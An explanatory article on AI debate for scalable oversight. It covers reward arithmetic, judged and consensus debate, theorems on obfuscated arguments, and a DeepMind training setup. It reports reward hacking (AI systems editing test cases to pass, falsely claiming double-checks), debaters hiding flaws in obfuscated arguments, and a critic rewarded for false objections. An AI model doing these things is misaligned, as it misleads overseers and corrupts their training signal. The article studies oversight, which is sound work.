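# AI debate as a training signal, and the risk of rewarding agreement instead of correctness

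## Why training needs a judge, and the two kinds of debate

In AI research, debate refers to methods in which copies of a language model exchange arguments about a question. Developers can use the outcome to train the model, which matters most for tasks that have no answer key. There are two kinds. In *judged debate*, the copies compete to win the verdict of a judge, which may be a person but is usually a weaker model. In *consensus debate*, the copies read one another's answers, revise their own and settle the question by majority vote. Both produce a label that training treats as correct. The risk is that this label reflects agreement with the proposed answer, with the judge's prior beliefs or among the copies, rather than correctness.

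### Rewards and preference labels

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and samples from them, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model in training (the *policy*) writes several responses to a question, and an outside procedure gives each response a number (the *reward*). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less probable.

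*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced consensus debate, includes a word problem about the total number of gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are therefore 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. A solver can easily subtract the 35 a second time when counting emeralds, which gives 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and a total of 560.

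Suppose a policy attempts the question four times and answers 595, 560, 560 and 225. An answer key gives the 595 response a reward of 1 and the other three 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe in their survey, compares each response with the rest of its group:

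advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes a response more or less probable, and its size determines how strongly. If all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The calculation uses only the four rewards, not the content of the question about gems, so if the rewards favoured 560, the same update would make 560 more probable.

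Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without numerical rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a way to train straight from *preference labels*, which are records that one response to a prompt is better than another. For each pair the method minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − log(p(l) / p_ref(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred response and l is the dispreferred one. A response has probability p under the model being trained and p_ref under a frozen reference copy, normally the model before this training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model is held to the reference.

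Let w be a solution that ends in 595 and l one that ends in 560. At the start, the model is identical to its reference, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the 595 solution and halves that of the 560 solution, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β set to 1 the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The weight on further updates from this pair also drops, from 0.5 to 0.2, because the model now orders the two responses as the label does. If the label had marked the 560 solution as better, DPO would have taught the model the double subtraction just as efficiently.

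### What replaces the answer key

In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an answer key or a program supplies the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train an open language model. In its method, a response earns a fixed reward if a checking function confirms it and 0 otherwise. RLVR suits mathematics with numerical answers, machine-checkable proofs and code with test suites. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists such rewards among the core drivers of recent progress in AI.

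Yang and colleagues give two reasons why training can't always rely on answer keys. Every new task needs its own reference answer or tests, which are expensive to write in expert fields. Many tasks also have no single right answer. Several essays or research plans may be good, and which is best depends on the context or on consequences that appear much later. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of summarising long documents or a coding agent's activity, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. Even when a program can check the work, the check may be incomplete. In slightly misconfigured software environments, AI systems often edit the test cases so that they always pass.

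Human judgment is the obvious substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores, so they prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The scores then serve as rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that human labels are expensive and that developers typically collect them in advance, so as the policy changes, the labels describe responses it no longer gives. Even an expert may also struggle to assess the full output of an autonomous agent.

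*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses a model as the judge, so one judge can score many kinds of task without a separate reward designed for each. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for developers to have a previous-generation model judge the next one, which would make the judge weaker than the model it supervises.

A weaker judge makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit during training. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as an unprotected test file, but adds that the boundary is fuzzy. A judge with systematic errors produces a flawed reward. If it gives extra credit to solutions that claim to have been double-checked, the model will learn to make that claim whether or not it checked anything.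 Random errors do less damage because, over many examples, they don't push the model in a consistent direction.

The general problem is *scalable oversight*, or how to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) frames it around systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers often study a smaller version of the problem, in which a small model acts as the judge and supervises a larger one.

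Researchers test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In the version used by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge may also ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

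Some experiments assign the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues use *open consultancy*, in which the model defends its own solution. This is the fairer comparison for training, because a policy in training chooses its own answers, and forcing the consultant to defend wrong ones can make consultancy look worse than it is.

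### One question through both kinds of debate

In a judged debate on the gems question, one copy of the model acts as *proposer* and answers 560, showing its working. Another copy, given different instructions, acts as *critic* and replies that the number of emeralds is twice 140, or 280, and that the problem requires subtracting 35 only once. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, then decides whether 560 is correct.

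In their 2026 training set-up, Kenton and colleagues query the judge eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes. If two of the eight verdicts accept 560, the proposer receives 0.25 and the critic 0.75. The two rewards add up to 1, so the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. The label here is a verdict on one particular answer. A low reward makes the proposer less likely to repeat the double subtraction, provided other attempts at the question score higher. The hope is that the judge need not be able to solve the problem alone, because the critic has pointed to one line that the judge can check.

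Consensus debate has no judge. In an example from Du and colleagues, two copies of a model solve a problem about counting gems. The first reaches 225 by trial and error, while the second calculates 595. Each then reads both solutions and answers again. The first copy now finds the right number of rubies but subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560, while the second stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer 595, which becomes the result.

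Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) turn such a result into training data in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. The *majority label* is the most common final answer, treated as if it were correct. New responses that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Alternatively, DPO trains the model on pairs in which a response from the majority is preferred to a dissenting one. The gems debate would yield no such pair, since nobody dissents by the end. Simpler methods skip the discussion and take the most common answer among independent samples.

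A critic in a judged debate is rewarded for exposing an error, and a judge outside the argument makes the decision. The copies in a consensus debate have no opponent. They are told to update their answers in light of the others' answers, and a copy that abandons a correct answer faces no penalty during the discussion.

The two ideas also began with different purposes. Du and colleagues proposed consensus debate for use when a model answers questions. Copies of the model debate each new question and give the user a final answer, while the model's parameters stay the same. They mention in passing that the output could also become training data. Judged debate was a training procedure from the start. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), agents improve by debating against each other, and after training they can state their answers without a debate.

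Researchers also run judged debates at answering time to see whether the arguments help a judge assess a fixed set of answers. This is a useful test of the label, but it cannot establish what happens over many steps of training, as the debaters adapt to whatever the judge rewards.

### Three ways of rewarding agreement

A judge may accept whatever the policy proposes. If the proposer offers the wrong answer 560 with tidy working, the judge may find each step plausible and approve it, giving the wrong answer a reward of 1. This tendency is *over-endorsement*, which *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls "agreeableness bias". The judge recognises correct answers well but rarely rejects incorrect ones. Raw accuracy can hide this. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 90% of the time, but under GRPO the policy learns nothing from its verdicts because every response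 gets the same reward.

Elasky and colleagues consider wrongly accepting an answer more harmful than wrongly rejecting one, because wrong acceptance teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejection only withholds reward. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it understates the harm of wrong rejections. Under a group-relative update, a correct response that scores 0 while others in its group score 1 has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

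A judge may also favour what it already believed. Suppose it works through the gems question before reading the debate, subtracts the 35 twice and gets 560. The proposer then gives the correct answer, 595. The judge compares this with its own result, finds the critic's objections persuasive and gives the proposer's solution a reward near 0. A policy trained against this judge learns to reproduce its mistake. The prior belief can also come from outside the judge's own reasoning. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines confirmation bias in judges that receive a false hint along with the material to assess. An over-endorsing judge would have accepted 595, so telling judges to be more sceptical of proposers might reduce over-endorsement but could make this error worse.

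In consensus debate, agreement among the copies defines the label. Let three copies discuss the gems question, two of which subtract the 35 twice. The third has 595. It reads two matching solutions and either gives way or loses the vote, and in both cases the majority label is 560. Scoring the four attempts from the earlier example against this label reverses the lesson:

| Response | Reward from answer key | Advantage | Reward from majority label | Advantage |
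|---|---|---|---|---|
| 595 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| 560 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 560 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 225 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

Training now suppresses two responses, including the correct one. If the third copy keeps answering 595 to the end, DPO does no better, because the debate then produces a pair that prefers 560 over 595.

Majorities deserve some trust when errors are independent. If three copies each get a fifth of questions wrong, independently of one another, at least two will be wrong on only about a tenth of questions. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong on a fifth, so voting doesn't help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) makes this point about panels of AI judges, whose similar training can lead them to make the same mistakes. The point applies even more to copies of a single model, which share all of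 their training, and Yang and colleagues warn that rewards based on agreement can reinforce errors common to a model's outputs.

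## The rules of judged debate and what has been proved about them

The critic in the gems debate wins by pointing to one wrong line, which the judge can check without solving the whole problem. Theorists have studied which rules would let a weak judge reach correct verdicts in this way on questions far beyond its own ability, and how much work the debaters would have to do. They use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their theorems concern idealised debaters and judges, so they describe what a set of rules could achieve with very good play, and they also identify rules that fail even under those conditions.

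### The original game

In the game that Irving and colleagues defined in 2018, two debaters receive a question and each chooses an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which debater gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to maximise its chance of winning.

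Suppose two debaters, called Alice and Bob in the theoretical papers, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every turn, so the debate should continue until one debater sees no way to change the verdict again and resigns. Alice can't switch her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

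A complete case for Bali would be a branching tree of arguments, covering every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. With ten possible statements at each turn, a six-turn debate could take a million different courses. The judge reads only one of them, which is enough if both debaters play well. If there had been a better objection than the passport, Alice would have used it, so Bob's success in answering that objection is evidence that he could answer the others too. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best opening move depends on an immense tree of possible games, but a novice can watch two strong players finish a single game and count the score.

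The scheme assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, neither debater can do better than to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat whether the assumption holds as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. Their own experiment was a small game about images of handwritten digits.

To see how much a judge could gain from debate in principle, they replace the person with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can answer some questions alone, and more if a model proposes a solution that the program only has to check. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but checking two proposed factors takes one multiplication. Adding an opponent lets the program settle still more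 questions, because Alice now wins only if she can make a statement to which Bob has no successful reply. Each further turn adds another layer of reply and counter-reply.

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns may also grow polynomially, then for every question in a class called PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate produces the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. The computation may take exponentially many steps, because the computer can reuse its memory. One example is whether a player can force a win in a version of Go with a turn limit.

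Their example is counting the prime numbers below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it in the same way, and after 100 rounds a single number remains. The judge has only had to do about 100 subtractions and test whether one number is prime. If Alice's total is correct, Bob has no winning reply.

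But Bob must know which half is wrong to play his part, so he has to count primes himself. The fastest method the paper cites needs roughly 2^50 steps (about 10^15) for this range, and the number of steps doubles each time the range quadruples. For the primes below 2^1000, it would need about 10^150 steps, far too many for any computer. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical models to reach all of PSPACE.

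### Obfuscated arguments

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The questions came from a book of short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates fell short, partly because dishonest debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant.

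The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so a debater who relies on a vague term must settle its meaning in advance or risk being contradicted by its own copy. With language models, creating the copy only requires running the same model again without the later messages. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

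It doesn't help against *obfuscated arguments*, a problem that Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose few flawed steps are hidden among many sound ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that fast tests show isn't prime but that no practical method can factor. A dishonest Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. He has to guess, and Alice then splits the range he chose. If every guess is a coin flip, he is still pursuing a false claim after 20 rounds in about one debate in a million. In the others, the judge examines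 a true claim and rules for Alice.

The judge can't accept Bob's general doubt as a refutation, because a dishonest Bob who faces a long but correct proof could also insist that there must be an error somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is correct, and two debaters who disagree about whether an error is likely.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. They were more worried that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, the debater asserts a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and true about half the time if the answer is wrong. The debater uses the sub-claim to support the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. At the early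 branches of the argument, nobody can tell which half contains the mistake.

Honest arguments were hard to judge too. Two that Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than halfway already had about 30 steps each. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

For debaters with limited computing power, this removes most of the PSPACE theorem's guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only claims that the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity terms, debate can then settle only questions in the class MA, which are those with a polynomial-length proof that a randomised program can check.

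### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscated arguments by having Alice write everything out. They represent human judgment as an *oracle*, which answers yes or no without explaining why. The debaters learned enough about human judgment in training to predict the oracle's answers, but the verifier, a simple program that runs the debate, has to ask real people. The aim is to keep the number of these requests constant however large the task becomes.

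Alice writes out her argument step by step, including every point that requires human judgment. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong. The verifier looks only at that step and the earlier steps it depends on, consults a person if necessary, and declares a winner. Even for a long legal contract, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

For an argument of T steps, the honest debater must do work roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgments doesn't depend on T. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because any flaw must be in one of the written steps, and Bob can check them one at a time.

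People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses an oracle that gives each answer with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 3/4. If Bob challenges her, the verifier puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

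The argument may also contain random choices, and Alice must not control them. If she did, she could pick a slightly lucky outcome at every step and reach a conclusion that random choices would almost never produce. Irving and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their own proposal. To prevent it, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the outcome. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is truly random and independent of the other.

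This version requires the argument to be robust, meaning that if none of the oracle's probabilities changes by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K × δ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so it stays constant only if K does. Even then the number can be large, since K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment with the figures in the published protocol. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgments grows, but doesn't give a practical number to collect.

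The main limitation, however, is that the guarantee covers only arguments that a person could verify by reading the full transcript. A model that writes software would have to document all of its code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument a person could judge may be far too long for the model to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

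### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into sub-claims, but give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false sub-claim. He only estimates how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimate is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
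2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also offers q sub-claims that together would settle the matter.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the procedure starts again from her bet. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

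Alice's reward in each round is

reward = (1/ρ)^k × a × (m − p)

and Bob receives the negative of this amount. Here p is Bob's old probability for the claim under discussion. To obtain m, the protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's new probabilities and sets m to 1 if they support the claim and to 0 if they don't. Alice's bet a is +1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. The round number k counts down from d to 0, so with ρ above 1 the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each time. A Bob who misleads early on must eventually contradict himself or face the human judgment, and by then the stakes are high enough to outweigh whatever he gained before. Alice also receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

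Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, and the human judge decides whether it is true. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Obfuscation now works against Alice, because she doesn't know which sub-claim is false either and so can't find an error in Bob's estimates.

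The guarantee has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable (in a sense explained below), she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of comparable computing power can hold her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. Against that Bob, an Alice who is right on 80% of questions earns at most about 80% of what a fully correct Alice can secure, which gives her a reason to be right more often.

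An argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, so small errors in the sub-claims can't have an outsized effect. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

Without stability, Bob could cheat by spreading his error across many sub-claims. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims all being true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then rejects the conclusion outright, although his probability for each sub-claim is off by only one percentage point. Alice gains little by pointing out so small an error.

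The drawback is that Alice loses even with a correct argument if it is unstable. A mathematical proof is the typical example, since one false step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable. They suggest that debaters could provide machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for fuzzier ones. In software, Alice would need enough overlapping tests that the case for her code didn't depend on any single one.

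The bound on Bob's computation also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, q. It contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with an algorithm that needs the correct answers. Nobody has those answers, so in practice he would have to come from training.

### Guarantees of different strength

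Bob's strategy in this theorem is chosen in response to one particular strategy of Alice's. This arrangement is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*: a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower who has seen it chooses the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower who knows that the leader will play rock can win with paper, but paper loses if the leader changes to scissors. By contrast, a *dominant strategy* is at least as good as any alternative whatever the opponent does.

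The difference matters in training because both models keep changing. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, every update to Alice may make Bob's strategy obsolete, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The prover-estimator guarantee is also *average-case*. At or near equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε depends on how often the theorem's conditions hold and how close the players are to equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, nearly 5% of the answers may be wrong, and all of them could concern the same rare but important topic. A *worst-case* guarantee would apply to each question separately.

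### Debate with a limit on sensitivity

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen presented a protocol with a dominant strategy for each debater and a worst-case guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate and has simpler rules:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answer must follow from these by a rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote.
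2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the next round.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the person's.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 2/3 of the papers do. If at most half actually do, she must have misreported at least 1/6 of all papers, all of them among the 2/3 she counted as support. If Bob checks a random paper from that 2/3, his chance of catching a lie is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. The sensitivity ρ is the inverse of this minimum chance, so ρ = 4.

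Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single misreported paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob can be certain only after checking all 50. For 99 papers, the chances work out as follows:

| Papers that Alice counts as support | Misreported papers needed for a false majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
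| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice may rely on a majority of 66 papers but not on a majority of 55. She has to bring evidence with a wide margin or split the question differently.

The general measure, *fractional block sensitivity*, applies to any rule for combining sub-claims. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Whenever reversing some set of Alice's answers would overturn her conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition, and Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. With 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9.

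If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her false answers would overturn it. The false answers therefore form one of the sets in Bob's calculation and have a total weight of at least 1. Since the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

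A human may be unable to judge quickly whether a paper is correct, in which case Alice splits that claim again. If the original answer is false, the claim reached after d rounds is also false with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64. With q = 99 sub-claims at every split, the full tree has q^d = 99³ = 970,299 final claims. If Bob and the judge repeated the debate 293 times, checking one final claim each time, they would catch a false answer with a probability of 99%.

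This reduces the combined work of the debaters and the judge. Doubly-efficient debate on the same tree would need only one human judgment, but Bob would first have to look through the whole tree.

If Alice can answer the sub-claims and find a split that isn't too sensitive, she wins every debate by being honest. Bob's sampling rule works against every possible Alice on every question, and it is mechanical enough that a program with a source of random numbers could play his part. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient reduces to a protocol with a single prover and the same guarantees. In such models, the opponent does work that the judge's side could also do, rather than supplying knowledge that only a rival expert would have.

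Sensitive arguments are still excluded, as in prover-estimator debate. If 99 steps must all be correct, one error overturns the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 99 and sampling takes no less work than a complete search. Raising the limit admits more arguments but increases the work needed to check them. With the limit at ρ = 50, three rounds would catch a false answer in as few as one debate in 125,000.

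### Why better rules alone cannot do more

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that this number of questions is close to the minimum. Suppose that every split in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Any procedure that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε then needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions to the oracle. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 5% chance of error, this means at least 58 questions. The bound holds even if the procedure has access to the whole tree and help from an honest Bob.

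To prove this, the paper starts from a tree in which Alice's answers to the final claims are all correct. The procedure checks m of them. There is always a set of final claims whose answers, if different, would overturn the conclusion, and the probability that the procedure checks any of them is at most m/ρ^d. If exactly those answers are changed, then unless m is close to ρ^d, the procedure will usually collect the same evidence as before and reach the same verdict, which is now wrong.

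The bound is *instance-wise*, meaning that it applies to every tree, not just the worst cases. It assumes that human judgment is a black box that can only be queried. Protocols outside AI safety have overcome similar barriers by using the internal structure of a computation. The classic result IP = PSPACE shows that a weak verifier can check any problem in PSPACE with the help of a single untrusted prover, but the verifier needs a precise mathematical description of the problem. For human judgment, this would amount to reading the code that produces a person's opinions, which the paper describes as implausible. The paper leaves open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough. Until someone finds one, new rules for the debaters can't make sensitive arguments easy to verify.

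### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers only the judge's effort. It measures that effort by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the right verdict.

For a question that a circuit of about a million logic gates can answer, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs, which total 23 bits. For a circuit of s gates, the total is log₂ s + 3.

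Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain their main theorem by applying the same trick to the judge's computation. If debate can decide a question efficiently, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. Doubling the length then adds at most a fixed number of bits. This bound can't be lowered much. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can take account of at most 2^ℓ different positions, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, ℓ must be at least log₂ n.

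The measure ignores the length of the debate, and the theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the circuit example, Alice writes a million values so that the judge can read only three. The result therefore doesn't show whether realistic debaters could find the decisive point, which obfuscated arguments make hard to find.

### The judge as the source of truth

These theorems assume that the judge's decisions are correct, however few the judge has to make. In the models with a human oracle, this is true by definition, because the correct answer to a final claim is whatever the oracle returns. The correct answer to the original question is whatever follows from the final claims.

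Even random mistakes can do considerable harm. Suppose that a single loss in the 293 repeated debates counts as a refutation, and that the judge is wrong about 1% of final claims at random. An honest Alice would then lose at least one debate, and therefore the case, about 95% of the time. Asking several people about each disputed claim would reduce such errors, but it wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake.

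*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies a related model in which a person carries out the checks and can make mistakes. It uses one limit on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Anyone applying the theorem has to supply both limits, so it can't establish that a particular judge is reliable. For debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list as an open problem the case where the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. Irving and colleagues had already worried in 2018 that a judge who believed a false statement from the start might keep believing it whatever the debaters argued.

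None of the protocols protects against a judge who is systematically wrong. If the judge in the gems debate believes that the problem also subtracts 35 from the emeralds, the oracle will confirm it each time the question comes up, and Alice wins by answering 560.

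## Turning a judge's verdict into a training reward

The judge in a training run is usually a model that makes mistakes, so researchers can't use the theorems to predict whether debate will improve the policy's answers. They have had to train debaters to find out.

The first experiments trained models to argue for answers they had not chosen. Radhakrishnan described one in a 2023 progress update from the AI company Anthropic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adapted DPO to multi-turn debates. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions about short stories and made debaters defend a wrong answer half the time. In the 2024 experiment, the judge couldn't read the story and saw only the quotations the debaters selected. Michael later reported in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the judge became more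 accurate as the debaters grew stronger, and that debate was the only method for which this gain was significant. But because the researchers assigned the answers, the policy had no opportunity to learn to give better ones.

### One training step

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy that chooses its own answers. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The task was competition mathematics similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In the debate runs, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems, which were not used in training. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

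A training step with one critique works as follows:

1. The policy acts as proposer (called Alice in the paper). It reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as critic (Bob). It sees the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on the final answer. As in the gems debate, each debater's reward is its share of the votes.
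4. The training algorithm updates the model's weights using examples from both roles. There is only one set of weights, so the proposer and the critic change together.

The algorithm also needs to compare several responses to the same prompt, so it picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several versions of that turn. If it picks the first turn, the policy writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique. If it picks the second, the policy writes several critiques of one solution.

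Suppose the solution to the gems question is the correct 595, and four critiques of it win 0, 0, 1 and 3 of the eight votes. Their average reward is 0.125. The critique with three votes earned 0.375 for a false objection. Because that is above average, an update that compares rewards within the group makes the critic more likely to raise such objections.

After training, only the proposer's first answer matters. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney who argues a case regardless of its merits. The critic may even lie, as long as its attacks lead the proposer to give better answers.

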